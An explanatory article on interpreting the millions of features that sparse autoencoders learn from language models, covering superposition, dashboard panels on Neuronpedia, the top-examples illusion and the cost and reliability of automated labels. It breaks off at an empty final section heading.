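# Making sense of millions of learned features when no human can inspect them all

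## Why are there too many features to read?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by analysing its internal computation. It usually studies large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Since 2023 much of the field has relied on the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into units called features. Many features have a meaning that a person can recognise at once. For example, one responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to computer code that adds two numbers. The largest collections contain tens of millions of features, so researchers have had to build further methods, such as automatic labels and ranking rules, to decide which ones to look at.

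### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In the open models that the Qwen Team analyzed in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), this list is between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers long. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which is what most research on features describes.

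One way to interpret an MLP's activations is to take each neuron separately, collect the texts on which it fires strongly, and name what they have in common. This sometimes works, but often the texts have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

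The leading explanation is superposition. The network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a direction in the space of activations, which is a mixture of many neurons, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, a feature pointing one way also registers faintly along its neighbours. This interference is tolerable only if few features are present at once, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Language seems to meet this condition. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give newcomers the intuition that all the text on the internet touches an enormous number of concepts, while a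 single sentence touches very few. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the expected ordering, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed superposition in networks small enough to examine completely. One network had five features to store in only two dimensions, and it stored more than two of them when the features were rare enough. It is less certain that large models work the same way. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call superposition a useful theory that researchers have not tested much.

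Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition by forcing very few neurons to fire at a time, and concluded that the approach fails for language models. They explain why with a small example. Suppose four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D, are each followed by their own token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings even without superposition.

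### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the model stores features as directions, one can leave the model as it is and try to recover the directions afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. It is a second, much simpler network that trains on the activations of the first. Call one activation *x*, a list of *D* numbers, and let *F* be the number of features, usually many times larger than *D*. The encoder computes a strength for every feature:

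$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The *F* strengths together form the sparse code, "sparse" because nearly all of them are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the features that fired:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

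Each *d<sub>i</sub>* is a decoder direction, and the whole set of features is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and the builder sets λ to balance the two. This form assumes that every decoder direction has length one. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to match. Training finds the features by minimising this loss, without a human picking them, and researchers hope that the resulting directions match the ones the model uses.

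An invented dictionary with two dimensions and three features shows the steps.

| Feature | Decoder direction |
|---|---|
| Korean text | (0.8, 0.6) |
| HTTP requests | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Academic citations | (−1, 0) |

In this example, the encoder uses the same three directions with a bias of −0.2 each, the decoder bias is zero, and λ is 0.1. A Korean token has the activation (1.82, 1.24).

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction. Korean text gets 0.8 × 1.82 + 0.6 × 1.24 = 2.2, HTTP requests get 0.1, and citations get −1.82.
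2. It adds the bias and applies ReLU. The sparse code is (2.0, 0, 0), so only the Korean feature fires.
3. The decoder returns 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2).
4. The reconstruction misses by (0.22, 0.04), a squared error of 0.05. The penalty adds 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2, for a total loss of 0.25.

An HTTP token has the activation (1.2, −1.6). Its first number is well above zero, as it was for the Korean token. Anyone reading only that number would therefore find a polysemantic unit, but the dictionary separates the two tokens.

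In the example, the bias that set the HTTP feature to zero also lowered the Korean feature from 2.2 to 2.0. This shrinkage is a known flaw, and the penalty encourages it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with TopK, which keeps the *K* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With *K* = 1 and no bias, the Korean token keeps its strength of 2.2 and the squared error falls to 0.01. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold and leaves strengths above it unchanged.

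A transcoder is closely related to an SAE, but an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder, as *Gemma Scope* (2024) defines it, learns to approximate an MLP's output from its input. Its features therefore describe a step of computation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) point out that when the attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features in different layers become linear, which makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another.

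Most of the features learned from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model from early 2024, don't closely match any neuron in the model's earlier layers, so learning them did more than rediscover those neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features with every one of those neurons. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also had a language model write and test descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons. The features were clearly easier to describe, though some researchers now argue that neurons are readable after all.

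### How large the dictionaries are

Bricken and colleagues split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues published three dictionaries for one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

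These were single layers, whereas *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covered all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. The researchers trained two dictionaries, one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000, at each of four places in every layer: the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output and across the MLP (using a transcoder). That makes 256 dictionaries and some 21 million features for a model that is small by commercial standards.

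Later releases have mostly followed the Llama pattern of many dictionaries of moderate width instead of one giant one. McDougall and colleagues at Google covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each layer has SAEs at three places, in widths of about 16,000 and 256,000, for a total of more than 800,000 features per layer, not counting transcoders. At four layers of each model, they went up to a million features on the residual stream. The Qwen Team's release covers every layer of seven models, with widths from 32,000 to 128,000 and two versions of each dictionary, which multiplies out to 544 dictionaries and about 37 million features. It covers only the residual stream, and for six of the seven models only the base version, before chat training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since added the attention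 and MLP outputs for chat-tuned Qwen3 models.

Some of the features in these totals never fire. Builders call a feature dead if it doesn't fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. In the Claude dictionaries, the dead share grew with size, from about 2% in the smallest to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left around 12 million live features out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die when they took no countermeasures. They reduced the figure to 7% in their GPT-4 dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. The Qwen Team used the same loss term and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its dictionaries. The definition is a little rough, since a feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens would probably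 not fire in a sample of 10 million and would count as dead.

### Why builders keep enlarging them

Small dictionaries tend to leave out rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features, and found that this depended largely on how often each concept appeared in the training text. In all three dictionary sizes, a concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency reached roughly one over the number of live features. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have a better than even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. This is a strong reason to use larger dictionaries when looking for rare and dangerous behaviour.

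The need for accurate reconstruction also favors larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls predictably as the dictionary grows, and that a larger language model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error. Feature counts are therefore likely to rise as models grow, unless builders accept a coarser description. Nobody knows how many features a complete list would contain. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that collecting them for every layer would take more computation than training the model did.

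Larger dictionaries may not always be better. Some of the added features come from feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. A dictionary can also capture a concept without having a separate feature for it. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for New York State would together identify New York City. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly but explain nothing, because it would have a separate entry for each activation.

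### What it would take to read them all

Suppose a person needs one minute per feature, enough to glance at a few example texts and write down a guess. At that rate, 34 million features would take one person about 570,000 hours, or about 280 years at 2,000 hours a year. Skipping dead features, which don't need to be read, reduces the total for the Claude dictionary to 200,000 hours, or 100 person-years. The table uses the same rate for the other releases.

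| Dictionary | Features to read | Hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest, all features | 34 million | 570,000 | 280 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest, live only | 12 million | 200,000 | 100 |
| GPT-4, live only | 15 million | 250,000 | 125 |
| Llama Scope, all 256 dictionaries | 21 million | 350,000 | 175 |
| Qwen-Scope, all 544 dictionaries | 37 million | 620,000 | 310 |
| Qwen-Scope, 27-billion-parameter model, one version | 5.2 million | 87,000 | 44 |

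The totals for whole releases somewhat overstate the work because they count several dictionaries of the same layer and, in Qwen's case, several models. The last row is a fairer measure of the work needed to read one model once. Better training also adds to the work. The GPT-4 dictionary has half as many features as the largest Claude dictionary but takes longer to read because so few of its features are dead.

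Reading only the features that fire on a text of interest still takes a long time. In the Claude dictionaries, just under 300 features were active on an average token, which is nearly five hours of reading for one token at one layer. The sparser version of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen dictionary has 50 active features per layer, or 3,200 across 64 layers, which would take about 53 hours to read for a single token. Neighbouring tokens share some of their features, so the reading time for a paragraph would grow more slowly than its number of tokens, but it would still be weeks. One person would need more than 8,000 years to read the dictionary of a billion live features that the rarest concepts seem to require.

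## What does a feature's dashboard show?

A person spending a minute on each feature, as in the estimates above, would mostly be reading its dashboard, a page that gathers the evidence about the feature. Dashboards are usually found on Neuronpedia, an open-source website that Johnny Lin created for volunteers to explain single neurons. Lin and Bloom's *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* (2024) described the site's switch to sparse autoencoders, beginning with about 300,000 features of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. By November 2026, users could search 50 million features and other directions in models from Google, Alibaba, Meta and others.

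The layout comes from the dashboards Anthropic published with its first dictionaries in 2023. Callum McDougall rebuilt them as an open library, *SAE-VIS*, and the group Decode Research extended that library into *SAEDashboard*, which can generate data for Neuronpedia's pages. Visitors can open a feature by its number, pick one at random, or search the labels. They can also type in a sentence and get a list of the features that fire most strongly on it.

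### One page, panel by panel

Feature 20156 in one of Google's dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B is about dashboards. The dictionary has 131,072 features and describes the residual stream after layer 9.

The largest panel on such a page shows example texts. To find them, the software runs the model over a fixed collection of text and records how strongly the feature fires on each token. For this feature, Neuronpedia used 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a public mix of web pages, papers and code. The page shows the excerpts where the feature fires most strongly and shades the tokens it fires on. The reader then looks for what the excerpts have in common.

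Dashboards of this type can also sample examples from lower bands of strength, where a feature often responds to something broader. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) gives two examples from a model that sorts news articles. One feature's strongest examples are about nuclear weapons, but at about half that strength or less it fires on troops in Afghanistan and Iraq and on a threat from Pakistan. Another fires most strongly on the Space Shuttle and more weakly on the verb "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. A reader who saw only the top band would give both features too narrow a name.

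The firing rate, which Neuronpedia calls activation density, is the share of tokens on which the feature's strength is above zero. For the dashboard feature it is 0.003%, or roughly 80 to 110 of the collection's approximately 3.1 million tokens. A histogram next to the rate shows how many firings occurred at each strength, so a reader can judge whether the top examples are typical or come from a small group of unusually strong firings.

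Another panel lists ten output tokens that the feature raises and ten that it lowers. It requires no example texts. At the end of its computation, a language model gives every token *t* in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, by multiplying the final activation with a vector *u<sub>t</sub>* that belongs to that token. Higher scores mean higher probabilities of coming next. The software applies the same step to the feature's decoder direction *d<sub>i</sub>* alone:

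$$w_{i,t} = u_t \cdot d_i$$

The panel shows the tokens with the highest and lowest values of *w*. The model rescales its activation before it actually scores tokens, so these values are useful for comparing tokens within one page but don't translate directly into probabilities. The dashboard feature's list is clearer and easier to use than most on Neuronpedia.

| Model | A label on the page | Some of the tokens raised most | Firing rate |
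|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | dashboard | Dashboard (2.17), dashboards (1.60), DASH (1.23) | 0.003% |
| Qwen3-32B | take to describing action | eam (0.08), promot (0.08), Internet (0.08) | 0.004% |
| GPT-2 Small | JavaScript code snippets for creating image galleries | 2017 (1.09), UK (0.92), Corbyn (0.79) | 0.086% |
| Gemma 2 2B | numbers and separators | and (1.09), to (1.07), for (1.07) | 2.132% |

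The tokens that the dashboard feature lowers, including "Jews", "wine" and "bite", have no visible theme. This is common, according to *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024), which studied how much features raise or lower each token in the vocabulary. For most features, these values form a bell curve with a few outliers, and the outliers on the raised side are often related words. For some features, though, ten tokens are too few to show the pattern. One GPT-2 feature appeared to raise tokens made of two capital letters, but the full distribution showed that it raised many kinds of capitalised tokens. Another feature's dashboard made no obvious sense. Bloom and Lin split its distribution by whether a token begins with a space and found that the feature raises the tokens that don't.

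The list also covers only the feature's direct effect on the output. Gemma 2 9B has 32 more layers after this one, and any of them may use the feature for something else. *Query Lens* (2026) introduces a method that includes effects passing through later parts of the model, and it gives coherent tokens for some features whose direct list is unreadable. Models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2 also use the same vectors to read input tokens and to score output tokens, so an early feature that only marks the current word as "dashboard" may appear to promote "dashboard" as the next word. The list is good evidence that feature 20156 concerns the word "dashboard", but weaker evidence that the feature makes the model write it.

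The panel of similar features ranks other features by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions and this feature's, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Close neighbours may be near-duplicates or products of feature splitting, so opening a few helps show how narrow the feature is. Because the measure compares only what features add to the activation, similar features may still fire on different texts. Some pages for older dictionaries also compare the feature with single neurons. Neuronpedia's page for the GPT-2 feature in the table lists no neuron that makes up more than 0.5% of the feature's direction, as expected under superposition.

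The top of the page shows the labels, which language models write after seeing some of this evidence. Feature 20156 is labeled both "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" and "dashboard". Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that users can vote on labels and add their own. Some labels also have a score out of 100. A match between a label and the raised tokens isn't always independent confirmation, because Neuronpedia shows the ten most raised tokens to the model that writes labels like the second one. Where the evidence is less clear, labels can disagree completely, and the reader has to go back to the examples. One feature of Gemma 2 2B has three labels on Neuronpedia: "academic and professional actions related to analysis and research", "Tokens following common verbs", and a list that includes making money and answering questions.

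One of the two controls for running new experiments is a test box, which runs the model on any text the reader enters and shows where the feature fires. Lin and Bloom included it because the examples on which a feature fires most strongly "can be misleading". Testing can also reveal conditions for firing that no list of tokens would show. For example, Bloom and Lin found that a feature for girls' names fires on "ole" when it completes the name Carole, but not on "ole" alone.

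The second control is steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations while the model writes. The reader compares the result with the ordinary output. This is the only part of the page that tests what the feature causes, including its effects through later layers, and some features make sense only this way. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe one that makes Gemma 2 9B write words about reputation, although the texts on which it fires have no simple description. They also point out that any intervention looks meaningful if it is strong enough, because the model then produces much the same output whatever the prompt. A convincing demonstration therefore needs a moderate strength and several unrelated prompts.

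### What the collection of texts leaves out

The examples, the histogram and the firing rate all depend on the text that the software ran. For the Qwen3-32B page in the table, Neuronpedia used 16,384 excerpts of 128 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. If a feature fires on a share *p* of all tokens, independently each time, its chance of firing at least once in *N* tokens is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-pN}$$

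For a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens, *pN* is 0.21 and the chance is 19%. The next table compares three collections. The largest, which Neuronpedia used for a dictionary of Gemma 3 27B, has 238,145 chat excerpts of 512 tokens each.

| Page for | Tokens | Once in 1 million | Once in 10 million | Once in 100 million | Once in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 million | 88% | 19% | 2% | 0.2% |
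| Gemma 2 9B | 3.1 million | 96% | 27% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 122 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | 70% | 11% |

These chances are probably overestimates. Rare features tend to fire in clumps, because a document on an obscure subject mentions it many times while other documents never mention it. A single firing is also too little to interpret a feature. A feature would have to fire about once every 210,000 tokens for us to expect ten firings in the Qwen collection. This is a problem for safety research, where the features of most interest may represent behaviour that ordinary text hardly ever contains.

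A feature with almost no examples may still have a page. Neuronpedia rounds the firing rate to three decimals, so a rate of 0.000% in a collection the size of Qwen's means about ten firings or fewer. One feature with that rate on Neuronpedia still has a readable list of the words whose scores it raises, including "express", "explain", "tell" and "describe". The list is computed from the weights alone, so it doesn't depend on examples. The label is less dependable in such cases. On one Neuronpedia page for GPT-2 Small, the label is only a note that the feature did not fire in any of the examples given to the labelling model.

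The number of features that fire depends on the kind of text as well as the amount. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a collection of web text, through Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens. In a dictionary with 131,000 features, an average of 15% per layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. Lengthening the passages to 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionary, cut the share that never fired to 5%. Switching to the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data, while keeping the 256-token passages cut that share from 15% to 1%, or by about 18,000 features per layer. It also halved the share that fired no more than 200 times, to 15%.

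The dictionary's size mattered too. In a smaller dictionary of 16,000 features, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger dictionary had learned more features specific to its training data. If so, enlarging a dictionary to capture rare concepts also makes its dashboards depend more on which text is used.

### The top-examples illusion

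Even a page full of examples can mislead, because a reader usually starts with the strongest ones. The classic demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), predates sparse autoencoders. It examined neurons in the final layer of BERT, a Google language model that represents whole sentences. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, its top examples began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they were sentences in which a character takes something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. The top examples from each source suggested a clear meaning, but the three meanings were unrelated.

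To see how general this was, the researchers collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources. Two people then looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the set contained top examples or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 80% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 82% |
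| Random sentences | 14% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Random directions also had coherent top examples, which is a more serious problem because nobody would claim that BERT had learned a concept for each random direction. Coherent top examples are therefore poor evidence that the model has learned a concept for a given direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations for the illusion. The four sources occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the far end of a direction lands on different material in each. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours and resemble one another. Finally, people see patterns too readily, and some annotators reported about three times as many per direction as others. Some directions are still meaningful. For a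 small share of neurons and words, the word became steadily more or less common along the neuron's range in all four sources. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

A dictionary feature leaves less room for this mistake than a BERT neuron because it is inactive on nearly all text. The dashboard feature fired on about 100 tokens in its collection, so ten examples cover about a tenth of its firings. The risk is much greater for features that fire often. The last feature in the table of labels fires on 2.1% of tokens. That is about 100,000 firings in the 4.7 million tokens Neuronpedia used for its page, so ten examples cover about one in 10,000.

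When Paulo and colleagues had a language model label features from only the top examples, the labels were concise but didn't cover weaker firings. When the model saw examples of every strength, its labels were sometimes too broad to be useful. A person faces the same choice, and it seems safest to name the feature from its strong examples and then check how far down the range of strengths the name still fits.

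### Reading many pages through a table

A dashboard doesn't help much in deciding which feature to open. Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool that adds a sortable table of features for choosing which dashboard to view. They designed it for models that classify text and tested it on one that labels news articles as world, sports, business, or science and technology. The dictionary for that model had 6,144 features, and eight fired on each token.

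Each row of the table summarizes one feature's page. It gives the share of texts on which the feature fires, the model's error rate on those texts, a small histogram, the probabilities of the most likely classes and the top example. The user can sort the rows by a particular mistake, such as technology articles that the model labels as business, and then open the full page of any feature near the top. The ordering shows which features occur together with errors, but it doesn't show that they cause the errors. It also counts weak and strong firings equally.

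Five doctoral students, all familiar with sparse autoencoders, tried the tool in two-hour video sessions, which included 30 minutes to explore the news model freely. They found the sorting helpful and gave the tool an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as good. The study did not measure whether their conclusions about the model were correct.

The students' complaints apply to dashboards in general. The short excerpts often left out context they needed. Some features had high error rates on texts where the model's confusion looked reasonable, and without the full article the students couldn't tell whether the model or the dataset's answer was wrong. Copying an excerpt into the test box did not always reproduce the firing, because words outside the excerpt had contributed to it. Some students doubted the dictionary's quality because they found features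 that made no sense or behaved unexpectedly in tests. Most students wanted to start from a text and see every feature that fires on it, and one wanted to find groups of features that fire together and track the model's mistakes.

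## How does a language model label a feature?

Researchers search dashboards by label, so labels strongly affect which of the millions of features they find. Researchers usually give a language model the example texts from the dashboard and ask what they have in common. This is practical for a whole dictionary, but the label describes only when a feature fires, and only in those texts. Newer methods use the feature's effect on the output or its weights, or let the labelling model test its first guess.

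### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

The method is older than the large dictionaries. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and, for each neuron, picked the 20 that activated it most strongly. They gave GPT-4 these texts and the neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

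Most of the labels were poor. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had labels that scored 0.8 or more, and that most of these neurons weren't very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates even among the labels with the highest confidence scores, and little evidence that the neurons causally affected the concepts named.

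The labels were poor partly because no short description fits a polysemantic neuron. Bills and colleagues therefore searched one layer for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, alternating between writing a label and adjusting the direction to fit it. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions had an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the neurons of the same layer. The comparison favours the directions because the search optimised them for this score. Still, it suggested that a better unit than the neuron would get better labels, and sparse autoencoders provided such a unit within months.

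OpenAI also pointed out that example texts show when a neuron fires but not what it does, and switching to a better unit than the neuron doesn't solve this. A neuron that fires on full stops might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences, and the example texts would look the same in both cases.

### The pipeline for SAE features

Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to dictionaries and released it as an open library, *delphi*. It works as follows.

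1. Run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text, and store where each feature fires and how strongly.
2. For each feature, choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fires. The firing can come anywhere in the excerpt.
3. Put the excerpts into a prompt for the explainer, which here is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Double angle brackets mark the tokens on which the feature fires, and a list after each excerpt gives the strengths.
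4. Keep the last line of the answer, which the prompt reserves for the label.

Under the prompt's rules, the explainer must give a short description of the pattern, may not list alternative answers and may ignore uninformative excerpts. The prompt also includes a few solved examples. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." For a real feature that fired on "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression", the explainer wrote that the feature responds to prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal.

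Not every label is this informative. Paulo and colleagues took a sentence from their web text and printed labels for some of the features active on it, without picking the best ones. One label was "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", which would help someone looking for features about gender. Another described proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which covers nearly every noun.

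The researchers then tested variations of the method on more than 500 features. They compared labels by giving each one to a scoring model, which had to use it to tell real firings from false ones, a task where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The median score was 73% when the explainer saw 10 excerpts, 76% with 40 and 75% with 60. Asking the explainer to reason step by step first slowed it down without improving the scores. A small explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 70%, the 70B model scored 76%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human labeller each scored 75%. However, the human labelled only 100 features, and the researchers had tuned the prompt for Llama.

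If three such different labellers perform about equally well, a more capable labeller probably won't help much when given the same 40 excerpts. The excerpts also limit what any labeller could detect. If a feature fires because of something 100 tokens earlier, a 32-token window leaves out the reason. Paulo and colleagues expected to mislabel such features and left them for later work.

### Narrow labels and vague ones

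The choice of excerpts shown to the explainer matters more than most other settings. For example, one feature of Gemma 2 9B fires on the word "buffer". When shown only the excerpts where the feature fired most strongly, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When shown excerpts with every strength of firing, it described buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The second label is less tidy but more accurate. The scoring model used it to sort 93% of excerpts correctly by whether the feature fired, compared with 74% using the first label.

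The second feature is about food. Its strongest examples led to a label about meals, leftovers and the pleasure of eating, and the scoring model got 89% right using that label. The wider sample led to a label about words near prepositions, articles and expressions of possession or quantity, and the scoring model got 54% right, barely better than guessing.

Both failures come from the choice of excerpts given to the explainer. The top excerpts resemble one another, so the explainer can produce a precise description, but the prompt contains no evidence that weaker firings look different. Sampling evenly across ten bands of strength puts only four of the 40 excerpts in the strongest band. The other 36 may include firings that are close to noise, and a description that has to fit all 40 will also fit a lot of other text. The weak firings mostly hid the food feature's pattern, but they were part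 of the buffer feature's pattern because they share a string of letters.

The wider sample does slightly better on average, with a median of 77% against 73% for top examples alone. But someone reading a single label can't tell from its wording whether the feature is like the first case or the second, so the average is of limited use to them. Generating both labels would show where they disagree, but it would double the labeling work.

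### What a million labels cost

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling at $200 per million features, but their own token counts suggest a higher figure. They price one way of testing 100,000 labels with the same 70B model at $676, with about 19,600 input tokens and 249 output tokens per label, or $0.34 per million tokens. Forty excerpts of 32 tokens make 1,280 tokens per feature, or 1.28 billion for a million features, which would cost about $440 at the same price.

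This estimate leaves out the instructions, the solved cases, the lists of strengths and the answer. The repeated instructions in each testing prompt take about 700 tokens. If the labelling prompt needs about as many, the total is about 2,000 tokens per feature, or $680 per million features. A cheaper provider could account for the reported $200, but reusing stored instructions between prompts could not, because the excerpts alone cost more than twice that.

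| Basis of the estimate | Per million features | Largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary (34 million) | Qwen-Scope (37 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figure | $200 | $6,800 | $7,400 |
| Excerpts only | $440 | $15,000 | $16,000 |
| Excerpts and instructions | $680 | $23,000 | $25,000 |

The disagreement hardly matters in practice, because even the highest estimate for the Claude dictionary is far below the cost of paying one person for the 280 years they would need to read it. The estimates omit the cost of running the model over the 10 million tokens again for every new dictionary, and the cost of testing the labels. Testing a million labels in the way just described would cost $6,760, at least ten times as much as writing them.

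### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) labeled features without using any texts on which the features fire. They gave their explainer, GPT-4o mini, only lists of tokens, which they produced in two ways.

The first, VocabProj, scores tokens in the same way as the dashboard's list of raised and lowered tokens, except that it first applies the model's final normalisation to the decoder direction. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The second, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages, first normally and then with the feature held at a high strength. It averages the change in each token's logit and gives the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. Because TokenChange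 runs the model, it captures the effects of later layers, which VocabProj misses. Both take little compute, since VocabProj needs one matrix multiplication and TokenChange needs a few short runs, while the usual method processes millions of tokens.

One of their features shows how much the label depends on the evidence.

| Evidence | What the feature appears to be about |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it fires | Competition in business and finance |
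| Tokens that it makes more likely | War |
| Both | War as a figure of speech in business and society, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war" |

A researcher searching for features about military conflict would miss this one under its first label and might waste time on it under its second. Neither label is exactly wrong. The first describes when the feature fires and the second describes what it then adds, so a reader needs both to understand why a feature about war fires on business news.

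Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked how often this happens by reading both kinds of label for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B.

| How the two labels relate | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They mean much the same | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that combine into a fuller meaning | 23% |
| The output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| They have no clear connection | 13% |

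One feature has an input label about political events and an output label about days, weeks and months. It may help the model write dates when the topic is politics, though nobody seems to have tested this.

In larger tests on four models, labels from example texts better predicted what makes a feature fire, while labels from token lists better predicted what the model writes when someone strengthens the feature. The gaps were often large, up to 15% to 30%. For Gemma 2, giving the explainer all the evidence beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. Paulo and colleagues had already found a slight tendency, at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, for the features with the worst input labels to have effects that were easier to describe. The usual label, based on example texts, is therefore the wrong one to rely on for steering a model.

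Output labels also exist for features that never fire on the sample texts, where the usual method has no examples to show the explainer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and tried to make them fire with prompts based on their output tokens. They succeeded with 62% of those from the residual stream but only 9% of those from MLP layers. In most successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the marker that opens every text. The successes prove that these features can fire, but they are weaker evidence that the features play a role in ordinary text, where a word seldom appears alone.

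VocabProj depends on the vocabulary, and no word corresponds to a feature that tracks a token's position in the text. It also does badly in early layers, whose features mostly feed later computation instead of the output.

### Reading the weights

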